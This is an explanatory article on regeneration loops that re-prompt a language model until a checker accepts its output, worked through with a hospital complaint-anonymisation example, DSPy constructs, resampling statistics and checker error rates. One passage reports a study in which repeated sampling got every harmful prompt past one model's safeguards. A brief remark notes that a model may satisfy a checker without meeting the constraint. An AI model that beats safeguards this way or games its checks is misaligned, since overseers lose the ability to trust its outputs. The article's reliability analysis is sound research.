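# Regenerating language-model outputs under stricter prompts to enforce semantic constraints: effectiveness and failure modes

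## The regeneration loop and the argument for it

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers often need that text to obey a rule. For example, a summary must not reveal who wrote a letter, or an answer must rest on the documents supplied with the question. One common way to enforce such a rule is a regeneration loop, which checks the model's output and, if the check fails, asks again with a stricter prompt until a version passes or the attempts run out. Several programming libraries include one.

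### What a prompt fixes

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. For every possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text $y$ given the prompt $x$, written $p(y \mid x)$. So a prompt fixes a distribution over texts, and each run draws, or samples, one text from it.

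$T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model summarizing a complaint has written "The complaint comes from", and only two continuations matter: "Helen", with a score of 2, and "a", with a score of 1. The model continues with "Helen" 73% of the time at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%, so in principle the model gives the same text on every run. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) point out in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rule engines, that asking again at temperature zero does not help unless the input changes.

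### Rules about form and rules about meaning

A syntactic constraint is a requirement on form that a program can check without interpreting the text, such as valid JSON (a standard data format) or a 280-character limit. A semantic constraint is a requirement on what the text means or implies.

Builders of checking software draw the line in much the same place. The pipeline in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) turns user requirements into small Python programs, but only requirements from a fixed list: word and paragraph counts, keywords to include or exclude, response language, required opening or closing text, list format, punctuation. It leaves semantic, factual and stylistic requirements to a model that scores the text. Instructor's *Understanding Semantic Validation with Structured Outputs*, from the documentation of a Python library for getting structured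 data out of language models, makes the same division and gives "No sharing of personal information" as one of the criteria that a second model call can judge. For databases, Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, extend the traditional integrity rules of a database to the outputs of language models, and provide for both proactive and reactive enforcement. The regeneration loop is reactive, since it acts on finished text. (Constrained decoding, which blocks offending tokens while the model is still writing, is the main proactive alternative.)

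One example will serve throughout. Helen Marsh is the only night pharmacist at St Helen's, a small hospital. She writes a letter to complain that her manager left her without cover on the night of 14 March. The hospital wants a model to summarise the letter for its department heads, and the summary must not identify the complainant. Consider three drafts:

- Draft A: "Helen Marsh complains that her manager left her without cover on 14 March."
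- Draft B: "The night pharmacist complains that her manager left her without cover on 14 March."
- Draft C: "A member of staff complains that a manager did not arrange cover for a shift."

One line of code that searches for the name will catch draft A. Draft B does not contain the name, but any department head with access to the rota would know who wrote the letter, while a stranger in another city would not. Draft C is probably safe. Whether a draft identifies her depends on facts outside the text, such as who reads the summary and what they already know, so a ban on the name, which is a syntactic constraint, can only roughly stand in for the semantic one.

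An output is admissible if it satisfies the constraint, whether or not anyone has verified it. A checker accepts or rejects outputs, and can be code, a solver, another model or a person. If the name search is the checker, draft B is a false accept, an inadmissible output that passes. A false reject is an admissible output that the checker rejects. For example, a cruder search for "Helen" would reject draft C if it mentioned St Helen's. Handschuh and colleagues put replies that are "plausible but wrong" in a separate category and state that nothing in the reply itself reveals the fault.

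### The loop, step by step

Written out as an algorithm, with a limit of $N$ attempts, the loop runs as follows.

1. Send the original prompt $x_0$ to the model and draw an output.
2. Pass the output to the checker.
3. If the checker accepts, return the output and stop.
4. If the checker rejects and fewer than $N$ attempts have run, build a tightened prompt, which is the original with something added, draw a new output from it and go back to step 2.
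5. If the checker rejects and the attempts have run out, apply a fallback: raise an error, return the best output so far, or hand the case to a person.

A loop that resends $x_0$ without the tightening in step 4 is only resampling. The pass rate is the share of generated outputs that the checker accepts.

Tightening takes four main forms, and real systems mix them. After draft B fails a check by a person, the hospital's program could add any of these:

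- a restated rule, such as "The summary must not identify the complainant, directly or indirectly";
- an error message, such as "Rejected: the job title and the date together identify her";
- the failed draft itself, with a label that says it failed;
- an explicit prohibition, such as "Do not mention the job title or the date".

Instructor's model-based checker returns a verdict and a reason, and the library sends the error message back to the model with the next request. The pipeline in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) has a model write constraints for AI agents, verifies them, and allows only one regeneration. Its retry prompt includes the reason for the failure and a list of the other constraints that the replacement must not conflict with. Including the list is a sensible precaution, because a model can easily introduce a new fault while repairing another.

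Handschuh and colleagues call the loop "Critique and Repair". Rules first classify the failure, and the retry prompt then includes a description of the problem and the faulty reply. The loop stops at a fixed limit, or earlier if the same error message occurs twice in a row. In one recorded run, a model drafted a formal rule without its final full stop. The retry prompt included the parser's error message about the missing full stop, and the second draft passed every test case. Some failures end without a retry. The rules drop any statement that the source does not support, and a failed call to the model ends the process, with the reason recorded.

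A regeneration loop should distinguish a failed call from a rejected output. Instructor's documentation shows its own retry example ending with "Failed after retries" and gives the cause as an undefined variable in the example's code. A program that treats every exception as a rejection would respond to this error by tightening a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

### An exact case: Assert and Suggest in DSPy

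DSPy is a Python framework for building programs from modules, most of which make one or more calls to a language model. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added two constructs to it, Assert and Suggest, and defined their behaviour precisely enough to serve as a reference version of the loop.

Each construct takes a condition $e$, which is true or false of the output, and a message $m$. The program keeps a count $r$ of the retries so far and has a maximum $R$. For Assert there are three cases:

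- If $e$ is true, the program continues and $r$ returns to zero.
- If $e$ is false and $r < R$, the program adds one to $r$ and runs the failing module again with feedback.
- If $e$ is false and $r \geq R$, the program halts and raises an error with the message $m$.

Suggest behaves the same way in the first two cases. In the third, it logs $m$ as a warning, resets $r$ and continues to the next module with the failed output. Since $R$ counts only retries, not the first attempt, a module can produce up to $R + 1$ outputs before either construct stops retrying. The default in DSPy's documentation was two retries, which allows up to three outputs.

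For the complaint letter, a developer might write:

```
summary = summarise(letter)
dspy.Assert("Helen Marsh" not in summary,
            "The summary must not identify the complainant.")
```

The message here states the semantic constraint, but the condition tests for a string, and nothing in the construct ensures that the two match. The model could respond to the message with draft B, and the program would continue as though the constraint had been met.

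The feedback consists of the failed output and the message. In the documentation's example, a module must write search queries of at most 100 characters. The first query is too long, so the second prompt repeats the task and adds the failed query in a "Past Query" field and the rule in an "Instructions" field. The model then returns a shorter query. The retry prompt in this example also omits the first prompt's step-by-step reasoning field, so the two attempts differ in more than the feedback.

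The condition may be any expression that evaluates to true or false, including one that calls a model. In their program for writing tweets, Singhvi and colleagues use ordinary code to search for hashtags and count characters, then ask the model whether the tweet is engaging and whether it is faithful to the source material. In the code they print, the faithfulness question has "N/A" in place of the source material, so that check could hardly have tested faithfulness. They measured large gains in compliance on most of their tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

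### What replaced them

DSPy no longer supports its assertions, Assert and Suggest. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, the modules BestOfN and Refine replace them as of version 2.6. Both run another module up to $N$ times, including the first attempt. A reward function scores each output, and the score must reach a set threshold. A yes-or-no rule becomes a reward of 1 or 0 with a threshold of 1.

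BestOfN only resamples. DSPy caches answers to past calls, so each attempt gets a new identifier to force a new sample instead of a repeat of the first. According to DSPy's *Built-in module variants*, the module also sets the temperature to 1.0, whatever the developer's default, because its purpose is to produce varied samples.

Refine adds a tightened prompt that differs from the 2023 one. After an attempt falls short, it sends a model the module's source code, its inputs and outputs, the reward function's source code and the reward obtained. The model writes advice, which the next attempt receives as a "hint". The retry prompt includes the failed draft and the developer's own message only as far as the advice repeats them. If the reward function were the name search, the code sent to the model would contain the string "Helen Marsh" but nothing about job titles or dates.

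The larger change is that Refine, according to DSPy's source code, returns the highest-scoring output even when no output met the threshold. If all three attempts name Helen Marsh, all three score zero, and Refine returns the first without raising an error. A developer who wants Assert's old behaviour has to test the returned output again and write code to raise the error. DSPy's ProgramOfThought module, which has a model write Python code and rewrite it after execution errors, still raises an error when it runs out of rounds.

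| Construct | What the retry prompt adds | When the attempts run out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assert (2023) | failed output and developer's message | program halts with an error |
| Suggest (2023) | failed output and developer's message | program logs a warning and continues |
| BestOfN (current) | nothing | returns the highest-scoring output |
| Refine (current) | advice from a model | returns the highest-scoring output |

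### The argument in four premises

Instructor's documentation makes the most confident case for the loop, claiming that retries with error context create a "self-healing system" that recovers from failed checks without a developer's help. Handschuh and colleagues are more cautious and say that repairs succeed when the error message states the fix. Both claims rest on an argument that is easier to examine in parts. Let $A$ be the set of admissible outputs and $P(A \mid x)$ the probability that a single output sampled from prompt $x$ is in $A$.

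1. The model has a usable chance of producing an admissible output. $P(A \mid x_0)$ is high enough that a handful of attempts will probably include a summary like draft C.
2. The checker accepts only admissible outputs. It makes no false accepts, so draft B never gets through.
3. Tightening the prompt raises the chance of an admissible output. For a tightened prompt $x_k$, $P(A \mid x_k)$ is greater than $P(A \mid x_0)$.
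4. Tightening does not spoil the rest of the output. It has no harmful side effects, where a side effect is any change other than compliance with the constraint. The summary still tells the department heads that a member of staff worked without cover.

The conclusion is that within a few attempts the loop reliably returns an output that meets the constraints and is otherwise as good as one from the original prompt.

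The first premise makes it likely that the loop produces an admissible output before reaching the limit, and the second guarantees that any output the checker accepts is admissible. If both held comfortably, resampling under the original prompt would be enough. The third premise is the reason to tighten the prompt, and it matters most where the first is weak. For example, a model that almost never anonymises the letter under the original prompt may do so often once the prompt forbids job titles and dates. Relying on the third premise also requires the fourth, because a prompt that changes one property of the text may change others.

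The argument also needs two conditions missing from the premises. First, the checker must accept a fair share of admissible outputs. A checker that rejected every summary would satisfy the second premise, but the loop would never finish. Second, the program must return only outputs the checker has accepted. A loop built on Assert meets this condition because it halts when the attempts run out. Suggest, BestOfN and Refine can all return an output the checker rejected, and the second premise gives no assurance about such an output.

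## Sampling again with the same prompt

The argument's first premise is that the model has a usable chance of producing an admissible output. Resampling tests this premise most cleanly because the prompt stays the same, so attempts differ only by chance. This section assumes a perfect checker, which accepts every admissible output and rejects all others, although real checkers for meaning are imperfect.

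### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Write $p$ for $P(A \mid x_0)$, the probability that a single output from the original prompt is admissible. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Each attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the attempts are independent and all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one admissible output in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

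The first success comes on attempt $j$ with probability $(1-p)^{j-1}p$, so a loop with no limit takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

| $p$ | Success within 3 attempts | Success within 10 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% | Expected attempts, no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.9% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 89.3% | 14 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 5.9% | 18.3% | 149 | 50 |

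So whether a chance is "usable" depends on the number of attempts allowed. A loop with three attempts, the default for DSPy's old Assert, needs $p$ to be at least 0.63 to succeed 95% of the time.

### What the accepted outputs look like

Resampling until a checker accepts is an instance of rejection sampling, a standard method in statistics, and it has an exact property that tightened prompts lack. Take any admissible output $y$. The loop returns $y$ on attempt $j$ if the first $j-1$ attempts fail and the next one produces $y$, which has probability $(1-p)^{j-1}\,p(y \mid x_0)$. Summing over all attempts up to the limit $N$ gives

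$$p(y \mid x_0)\,\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

The loop returns some accepted output with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Dividing the probability that it returns a particular accepted output $y$ by this cancels the limit $N$ and leaves $p(y \mid x_0)/p$. This is the conditional distribution, which is the model's own distribution over outputs, restricted to the admissible ones and rescaled to sum to one. If the model is three times as likely to write draft C as some other safe summary of Helen Marsh's letter, draft C will also turn up three times as often as that summary among the accepted ones.

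Accepted summaries may still differ from typical ones. If safe summaries of the letter tend to be vague, the accepted ones will be too. The constraint causes this difference, not the retrying, so the conditional distribution is a natural baseline for judging the side effects of a tightened prompt.

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) build a method on the same distribution but replace the perfect checker with a score threshold. They say its main limit is that conditioning can move probability towards better outputs only if the model already gives those outputs some probability.

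The exactness holds for one prompt at one temperature. DSPy's BestOfN raises the temperature to 1.0, so its samples come from the distribution at 1.0 and not from the one the developer had set. Nor does the exactness extend to a batch of requests. A loop with a limit gives up most often on the hard requests, so easy ones are over-represented among those that get an answer. (When $p$ is very small, faster exact samplers can reach the same distribution by intervening during decoding.)

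### Temperature zero

A model at temperature zero gives the same text on every run, so $p$ is either 1 or 0, and $1-(1-p)^k$ equals $p$ however large $k$ is. In practice, rounding differences on the server can occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, but not reliably.

The earlier example of two continuations shows how much temperature matters. After "The complaint comes from", the next word was either "Helen" or "a". Suppose that every summary continuing with "a" is admissible and every one continuing with "Helen" is not. The chance of at least one admissible summary in three attempts is then zero at $T = 0$, 32% at $T = 0.5$, 61% at $T = 1$ and 76% at $T = 2$. Higher temperatures do not always help, because they also make unlikely tokens more likely in the rest of the text, and some of those will break the constraint.

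### Why an average pass rate misleads

The formula applies to one request with one value of $p$. A developer usually knows only the average $p$ over many requests, and putting that average into the formula gives an answer that is too optimistic.

Suppose the hospital summarises many letters. For 80% of them $p = 0.8$. The other 20% are like Helen Marsh's, where almost any detail identifies the writer, and for these $p = 0.02$. The share that pass at once is

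$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 64.4\%.$$

Within three attempts, the easy letters succeed 99.2% of the time and the hard ones 5.9%, so about 80.5% succeed overall. Treating every letter as having $p = 0.644$ would predict about 95.5%. With ten attempts, the true figure rises only to 83.7%, while the prediction is practically 100%. The same assumption also underestimates the mean number of attempts, giving $1/0.644$, or about 1.6, when the true mean is $0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$.

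Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the average-based formula overstates the chance of success with two or more attempts whenever $p$ varies between problems. This happens because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average is larger than its value at the average $p$. The true curve levels off at the share of problems that the model has some chance of solving.

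A higher average success rate per attempt can go with fewer problems solved over repeated attempts. An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two sets of three problems. The first has success probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 53%. The second has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, an average of 13%. With 20 attempts per problem, the expected share solved is 67% for the first set and 84% for the second, because the first contains a problem that 20 attempts will rarely solve.

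Real data have this kind of tail. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined attempts by small Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to get 159 harmful prompts past the safeguards of several commercial models. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, $k$, as the formula predicts. Averaged over problems, it usually fell much more slowly, as a power law proportional to $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows this power law exactly when the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$. If $b$ is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, where every harmful prompt got past the safeguards within the allotted attempts. It had no tail of very hard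 cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

So a developer who wants to know what resampling will achieve has to estimate success request by request and average afterwards. The usual estimator draws $n$ samples for a request, counts the $c$ admissible ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

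With 2 admissible outputs out of 10, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts is admissible is 53%. Sampling many different requests also helps. Bay and Yearick show that when attempts on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, with correlation $\rho$, any number of them gives at most as much information about the average as $1/\rho$ independent attempts. In the hospital example $\rho$ is about 0.42, so a thousand summaries of one letter give the hospital no more information about its average pass rate than two or three summaries of different letters would.

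### How often one of many samples is right

The best-known measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They took problems in coding and mathematics, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem at a positive temperature, and counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. The models are now old, but the pattern is instructive:

| Model and task | One sample | Many samples | If every problem had the average $p$ |
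| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) | about 100% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) | about 100% |

The last column applies the formula to the one-sample average. Resampling helps a lot, but far less than this calculation predicts. The same is true at sample counts closer to those of a regeneration loop. Five samples from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software issues, while the calculation predicts 58%. Those five samples still solved more issues than one sample from GPT-4o (24.0%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%), at less than a third of the cost.

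Repeated sampling did not help where $p$ was effectively zero. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to how little code those models saw in training.

Bay and Yearick analyzed released logs of repeated attempts and report that dependence between attempts at the same problem is close to zero. This supports the formula for a single request and indicates that the shortfall comes from variation in $p$ across requests rather than from dependence between attempts.

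Newer systems leave much less unsolved. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a perfect checker choosing among attempts would reach 98.9% on the second version of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. That figure pools attempts from every system on the public leaderboard, so it means that for nearly every task, at least one system succeeded at least once. The chance that a single model would succeed when run repeatedly with one prompt could be much lower, since different systems probably fail on different tasks. When a language model chose among attempts, the paper's best result was 86.5%.

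These benchmarks cover code, mathematics and computer tasks because those areas have reliable checks. The results are relevant to semantic constraints because whether a program meets its specification is partly a question of meaning. They don't give a value of $p$ for anonymising a complaint, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own letters.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on attempts, and the hospital example suggests how to choose it. Each failure makes it more likely that the letter is a hard one. The first attempt succeeds with probability 64%. The probability that the next attempt succeeds falls to 37% after one failure, 13% after two, and under 5% after three, because 97% of the remaining letters are then hard ones. For this mix of letters, it is sensible to allow three attempts before passing the letter to a person, and a limit of ten would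 mostly waste money.

When many requests share a budget, the order of attempts matters too. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies. One retries each problem until it is solved, then moves on. The other tries each problem once and returns to a failed one only after trying all the others. They prove that the second policy solves more problems for any budget, as long as the problems vary in difficulty. In the hospital example, retrying each letter until its summary is accepted takes 11 attempts per accepted summary in the long run, while a first pass through a large pile takes about 1.6.

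The gap can be unlimited. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all first attempts would succeed, yet the mean number of attempts needed to complete a request would be infinite, because very hard requests dominate the mean. Meir and colleagues note that the power laws measured for language models commonly imply an infinite mean. Their policy suits a batch job in which any accepted output is as good as any other, but a hospital that must summarise every letter would still be left with the hard ones.

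### Stopping rules with a guarantee

If $p$ were known, a developer could keep the chance of failure at or below $\epsilon$ by setting $k$ to the smallest whole number that is at least $\log \epsilon / \log(1-p)$. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) starts from this toy case and replaces the unknown $p$ with calibration, tuning the rule on past requests with labelled outputs. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that give error guarantees without assuming a particular probability distribution.

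Their procedure draws outputs one at a time and builds up a set of candidates. It discards a new output if it is too similar to one already in the set or if its estimated quality is too low. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or when the number of samples reaches a cap $k_{\max}$. Calibration chooses the three thresholds $\lambda$ (similarity, quality and confidence) so that the final set $C_\lambda$ satisfies

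$$P\Big(P\big(\exists\, y \in C_\lambda(X) : y \text{ is admissible} \mid \text{calibration data}\big) \geq 1-\epsilon\Big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means that at least 90% of future requests will get a set containing an admissible output, with 95% confidence that the calibration data were not misleadingly easy. For each setting of the thresholds, the test counts the calibration requests whose set contains nothing admissible and computes the probability of a count that low if the true miss rate were $\epsilon$. With 100 calibration letters and a single setting to test, the hospital could accept the setting if it missed on at most 4. Testing many settings requires a correction for multiple tests.

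If no setting passes, the method abstains and returns no rule. This can happen when the cap on attempts is too low. In the hospital example, 20 attempts still leave about 13% of letters without an admissible summary, so a cap of 20 cannot support a 90% guarantee, which would take 35 attempts. Quach and colleagues used a cap of 20 in experiments on radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions. For targets their models could achieve, the average miss rate never exceeded the target.

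The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Calibration requests and future requests are independent draws from the same source. This excludes successive turns of a conversation, and a hospital whose complaints change in character after a reorganisation.
- The labels used in calibration reflect what counts as admissible. Labels that are too strict do no harm to the guarantee, but labels that are too lenient do.
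- The model, the prompt and the sampling settings stay as they were. A developer who edits the prompt has to calibrate again.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves, for a related method, that stopping early preserves the guarantee if the decision to stop depends only on the prompt and the samples. A stopping rule that used reference answers during calibration would break this condition, because those answers are not available when the method is in use.

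Later work mostly deals with requests that sampling never solves. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, calibrate the number of samples and an uncertainty threshold that filters out unreliable answers while limiting the risk of removing every correct one. They compute an upper confidence bound on the miss rate for each possible number of samples. They then choose the smallest number whose bound is below the target, and abstain if even the maximum number allowed is not enough. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects more generally that a sampling-based guarantee can be no stronger than the share of calibration cases in which a correct answer ever appears. Calibration can therefore certify that $p$ is already good enough, but it cannot improve $p$.

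A more basic problem for the complaint letter is that Quach and colleagues guarantee only that a set contains at least one admissible output. A set with one safe summary and one that names Helen Marsh satisfies the guarantee, but sending that set to the department heads would expose her. The program could pick out the safe summary if it had a perfect checker, but then it would hardly need the guarantee. A confidentiality rule needs a guarantee about the single output that the program releases.

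Emmenegger and colleagues make abstention a possible output. They mix the model's distribution with a fixed probability $\beta$ of abstaining (0.1 in their experiments), condition the mixture on a score above a calibrated threshold, and draw one result. If only admissible summaries cleared the threshold, the hospital's program would abstain mostly where it should, on 85% of the hard letters and 12% of the easy ones. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on biographies and mathematics problems, the method kept errors at or below the chosen level.

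However, that guarantee counts an abstention as correct, so its error rate can understate how often released outputs are wrong. If a program abstains on half of all requests and errs on 10% of the total, then 20% of the outputs it releases are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among released answers, which is the figure that matters to someone whose identity is at stake. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) also includes abstention in its guarantee, by adding a "Can't Answer" label to the set when a question has used up all its turns.

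All of these guarantees are averages over requests, and Quach and colleagues warn that theirs may not hold for a particular type of input. With three attempts, the hospital's loop succeeds on about 80% of letters overall, so it would meet a 75% target. But it would find no admissible summary for 94% of the letters from people like Helen Marsh, whose job alone identifies them.

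## Checkers for meaning and their mistakes

A regeneration loop can fail by running out of attempts or, because real checkers make mistakes, by returning a summary that identifies Helen Marsh and reporting success. The argument's second premise rules out the latter failure by assuming that the checker makes no false accepts. How few false accepts a real checker can make depends on what it compares the text with.

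### What each kind of checker can certify

Code is the most predictable checker because it always gives the same result for the same text. A pass shows only that the text meets the condition the developer programmed. In the name search, that condition is that the string "Helen Marsh" does not occur in the summary. Lee and colleagues treat deterministic checks like this as free of missed violations and false alarms. That is true for the rule as written, but not for a semantic constraint that the rule only approximates.

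Their semantic integrity constraints come in six classes, and code covers only part of the list:

| Class | Requirement | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | the value has a given type, range, format or length | code |
| Inclusion and exclusion | the text includes or leaves out certain terms, topics or styles | code for listed terms, a model for the rest |
| Grounding | the text rests on the source data | code for exact extracts, a model for summaries |
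| Soundness | the reasoning behind the output is valid | a model |
| Relevance | the output answers the request | a model |
| Assertion | any other condition | depends on the condition |

The hospital's rule is an exclusion constraint. Checking it would need a model, since no list of terms covers everything that could identify a complainant. In this design, the user sets a retry limit for each constraint and chooses whether the query carries on with the failed value, drops the record or stops when retries run out. Lee and colleagues present the design as a proposal and report no measured accuracy. They describe a query that asks for a patient's conditions in full detail but excludes personal information. If dates of diagnosis and hospital locations count as personal, no output is admissible and every retry fails. The complaint letter comes close to this, because department heads would need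 the job title and the date to fix the rota.

A developer can also have a model write the code rules, but first attempts are often poor. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, had models write small sets of Python checks and revise them over 20 rounds against labelled outputs. They scored each set by F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that are accepted, and runs from 0 to 100. On a benchmark of instruction following, the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's rules rose from 29.4 to 81.5, while the score for GPT-5.4's rose only from 28.5 to 42.6. These scores are inflated because they were measured on the same labelled outputs used to revise the rules, but Gemini's final rules still scored 79.5 on another model's answers. A developer who writes a plausible rule and never tests it against labelled outputs could easily be using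 one about as inaccurate as those first versions.

A database lookup comes closer to testing the hospital's constraint. A program could extract the job, date and place from each summary and count the staff records that fit. It would reject draft B because only one record fits "night pharmacist", and accept draft C because every record fits "a member of staff". A pass means that several people on the staff list match the extracted details. The check misses details that the program did not extract and facts that the database lacks, such as a quarrel that the whole pharmacy overheard.

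A logic solver works on formulas, so someone or something must first translate the text. Let $D(x)$ mean that the details in the summary are true of staff member $x$. The summary identifies the complainant if exactly one $x$ satisfies $D$. For draft B, $D(x)$ includes "$x$ is a night pharmacist", and the solver can prove a violation if its background facts include the rota. The translation may still be open to doubt, even though the proof is not. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of such translation, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) stress that a formula is faithful only relative to a vocabulary, the intended meanings of its symbols and a background theory. For example, if the vocabulary has only a single predicate for "passed some exam", no formula for "Every student passed some exam" can express which exam a student passed. Similarly,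 if the only relevant predicate is "the summary names $x$", the solver would let draft B through regardless of the rota.

Brunello and colleagues also warn that a solver can give the right answer even when the formulas are wrong. The hospital could therefore test its translation on a dozen letters, get twelve correct verdicts, and still have a faulty rule.

A model judge doesn't need a formal vocabulary. It can infer from draft B that a small hospital may have only one night pharmacist. However, a pass means only that this model, with this prompt, found no violation. If the prompt doesn't include the rota, the judge has to guess who could recognise the writer.

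People who do not know the rota have the same limitation. People also supply the labels used to measure the other checkers. In Lee and colleagues' design, for example, annotators label a sample of past verdicts. Any mistake the annotators share would not show up in the measurements.

### How many accepted outputs are admissible

Suppose a share $a$ of the outputs from a prompt is admissible (the $p$ of the resampling formula). The checker accepts admissible outputs at rate $t$ and inadmissible ones at rate $f$. Out of all outputs, a share $at$ is admissible and accepted, and a share $(1-a)f$ is inadmissible and accepted. The admissible share of the accepted outputs is therefore

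$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}.$$

For a checker with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, 93% of accepted drafts are admissible when $a = 0.6$, but only 33% when $a = 0.05$. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but when nearly all drafts are inadmissible, the small share it wrongly accepts can outnumber the good ones. For the hard letters in the earlier hospital example, where 2% of drafts are admissible, the figure is 16%, so about five in six accepted summaries would identify their writer.

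Dividing the accepted admissible share by the accepted inadmissible share gives a form that is easier to use:

$$\frac{\text{admissible}}{\text{inadmissible}} \text{ among accepted} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is admissible by $t/f$, here 9.5, whatever the initial odds. The required $f$ therefore depends on $a$, the share of drafts for a request that are admissible. To make 95% of accepted outputs admissible with $t = 0.95$, the checker may pass up to 7.5% of inadmissible outputs if $a = 0.6$, but only 0.26% if $a = 0.05$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing about 1,140 inadmissible drafts without a single false accept.

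More attempts do not change the share for a single request, because an accepted output has the same chance of being admissible whether it came on the first attempt or the tenth. Across many requests, the share falls. Take nine easy requests ($a = 0.6$) for every hard one ($a = 0.05$), with the same checker:

| Attempts allowed | Outputs accepted per 1,000 requests | Of these, inadmissible | Admissible share |
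| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 563 | 46 | 92% |
| 3 | 884 | 80 | 91% |
| unlimited | 1,000 | 126 | 87% |

As in the earlier hospital example, later attempts increasingly involve hard requests, for which most accepted outputs are wrong. Nearly one in five of the 437 outputs that unlimited retries add is inadmissible. The pass rate rises to 100% as retries increase, so a developer who watches only the pass rate will see steady improvement.

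A tightened prompt could help by raising $a$. The calculation then holds only if $t$ and $f$ stay the same, and they won't if the model learns to satisfy the checker without meeting the constraint.

### Measured error rates

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, report enough counts to calculate $t$ and $f$ for several checkers. Their own system, NSVIF, combines three of the kinds of checker above. A model splits an instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula that relates them. A model writes a Python program for each constraint that code can test, such as a word count, and a model judges each semantic constraint. A solver then combines the verdicts into one.

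The evaluation of NSVIF used 820 pairs of an instruction and an output, all English writing tasks. In 391 pairs the output satisfied the whole instruction, and in the other 429 it did not. The evaluation compared NSVIF with a plain judge, a judge with an automatically optimised prompt, a debate between three roles played by the model, and a version of NSVIF in which a model checks every constraint. All the rows below use GPT-4.1, and the last two columns apply the formula for the admissible share.

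| Checker | $t$ | $f$ | Admissible share if $a = 0.6$ | If $a = 0.05$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain judge | 99.5% | 81% | 65% | 6% |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 56% | 10% | 90% | 23% |
| Debate between three roles | 85% | 27% | 82% | 14% |
| NSVIF without code checks | 87% | 19% | 87% | 20% |
| NSVIF | 95% | 5% | 96% | 48% |

The plain judge accepted four fifths of the bad outputs, so a pass from it means very little. Optimising its prompt sharply reduced false accepts, but the judge then rejected almost half of the good outputs. NSVIF does better on both false accepts and false rejects, but on a request where 5% of outputs are admissible, about half of the outputs it accepts would be wrong.

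These figures probably overstate how well NSVIF checks meaning. Every instruction mixed semantic constraints with ones that code can test, such as word counts, and the judges did especially badly on the ones that code can test. The only semantic constraints were topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose as the least subjective. They also produced the bad pairs by changing the instruction so that a good output no longer met it. Mismatches made this way may be easier to spot than the one in draft B, which a model wrote while trying to comply.

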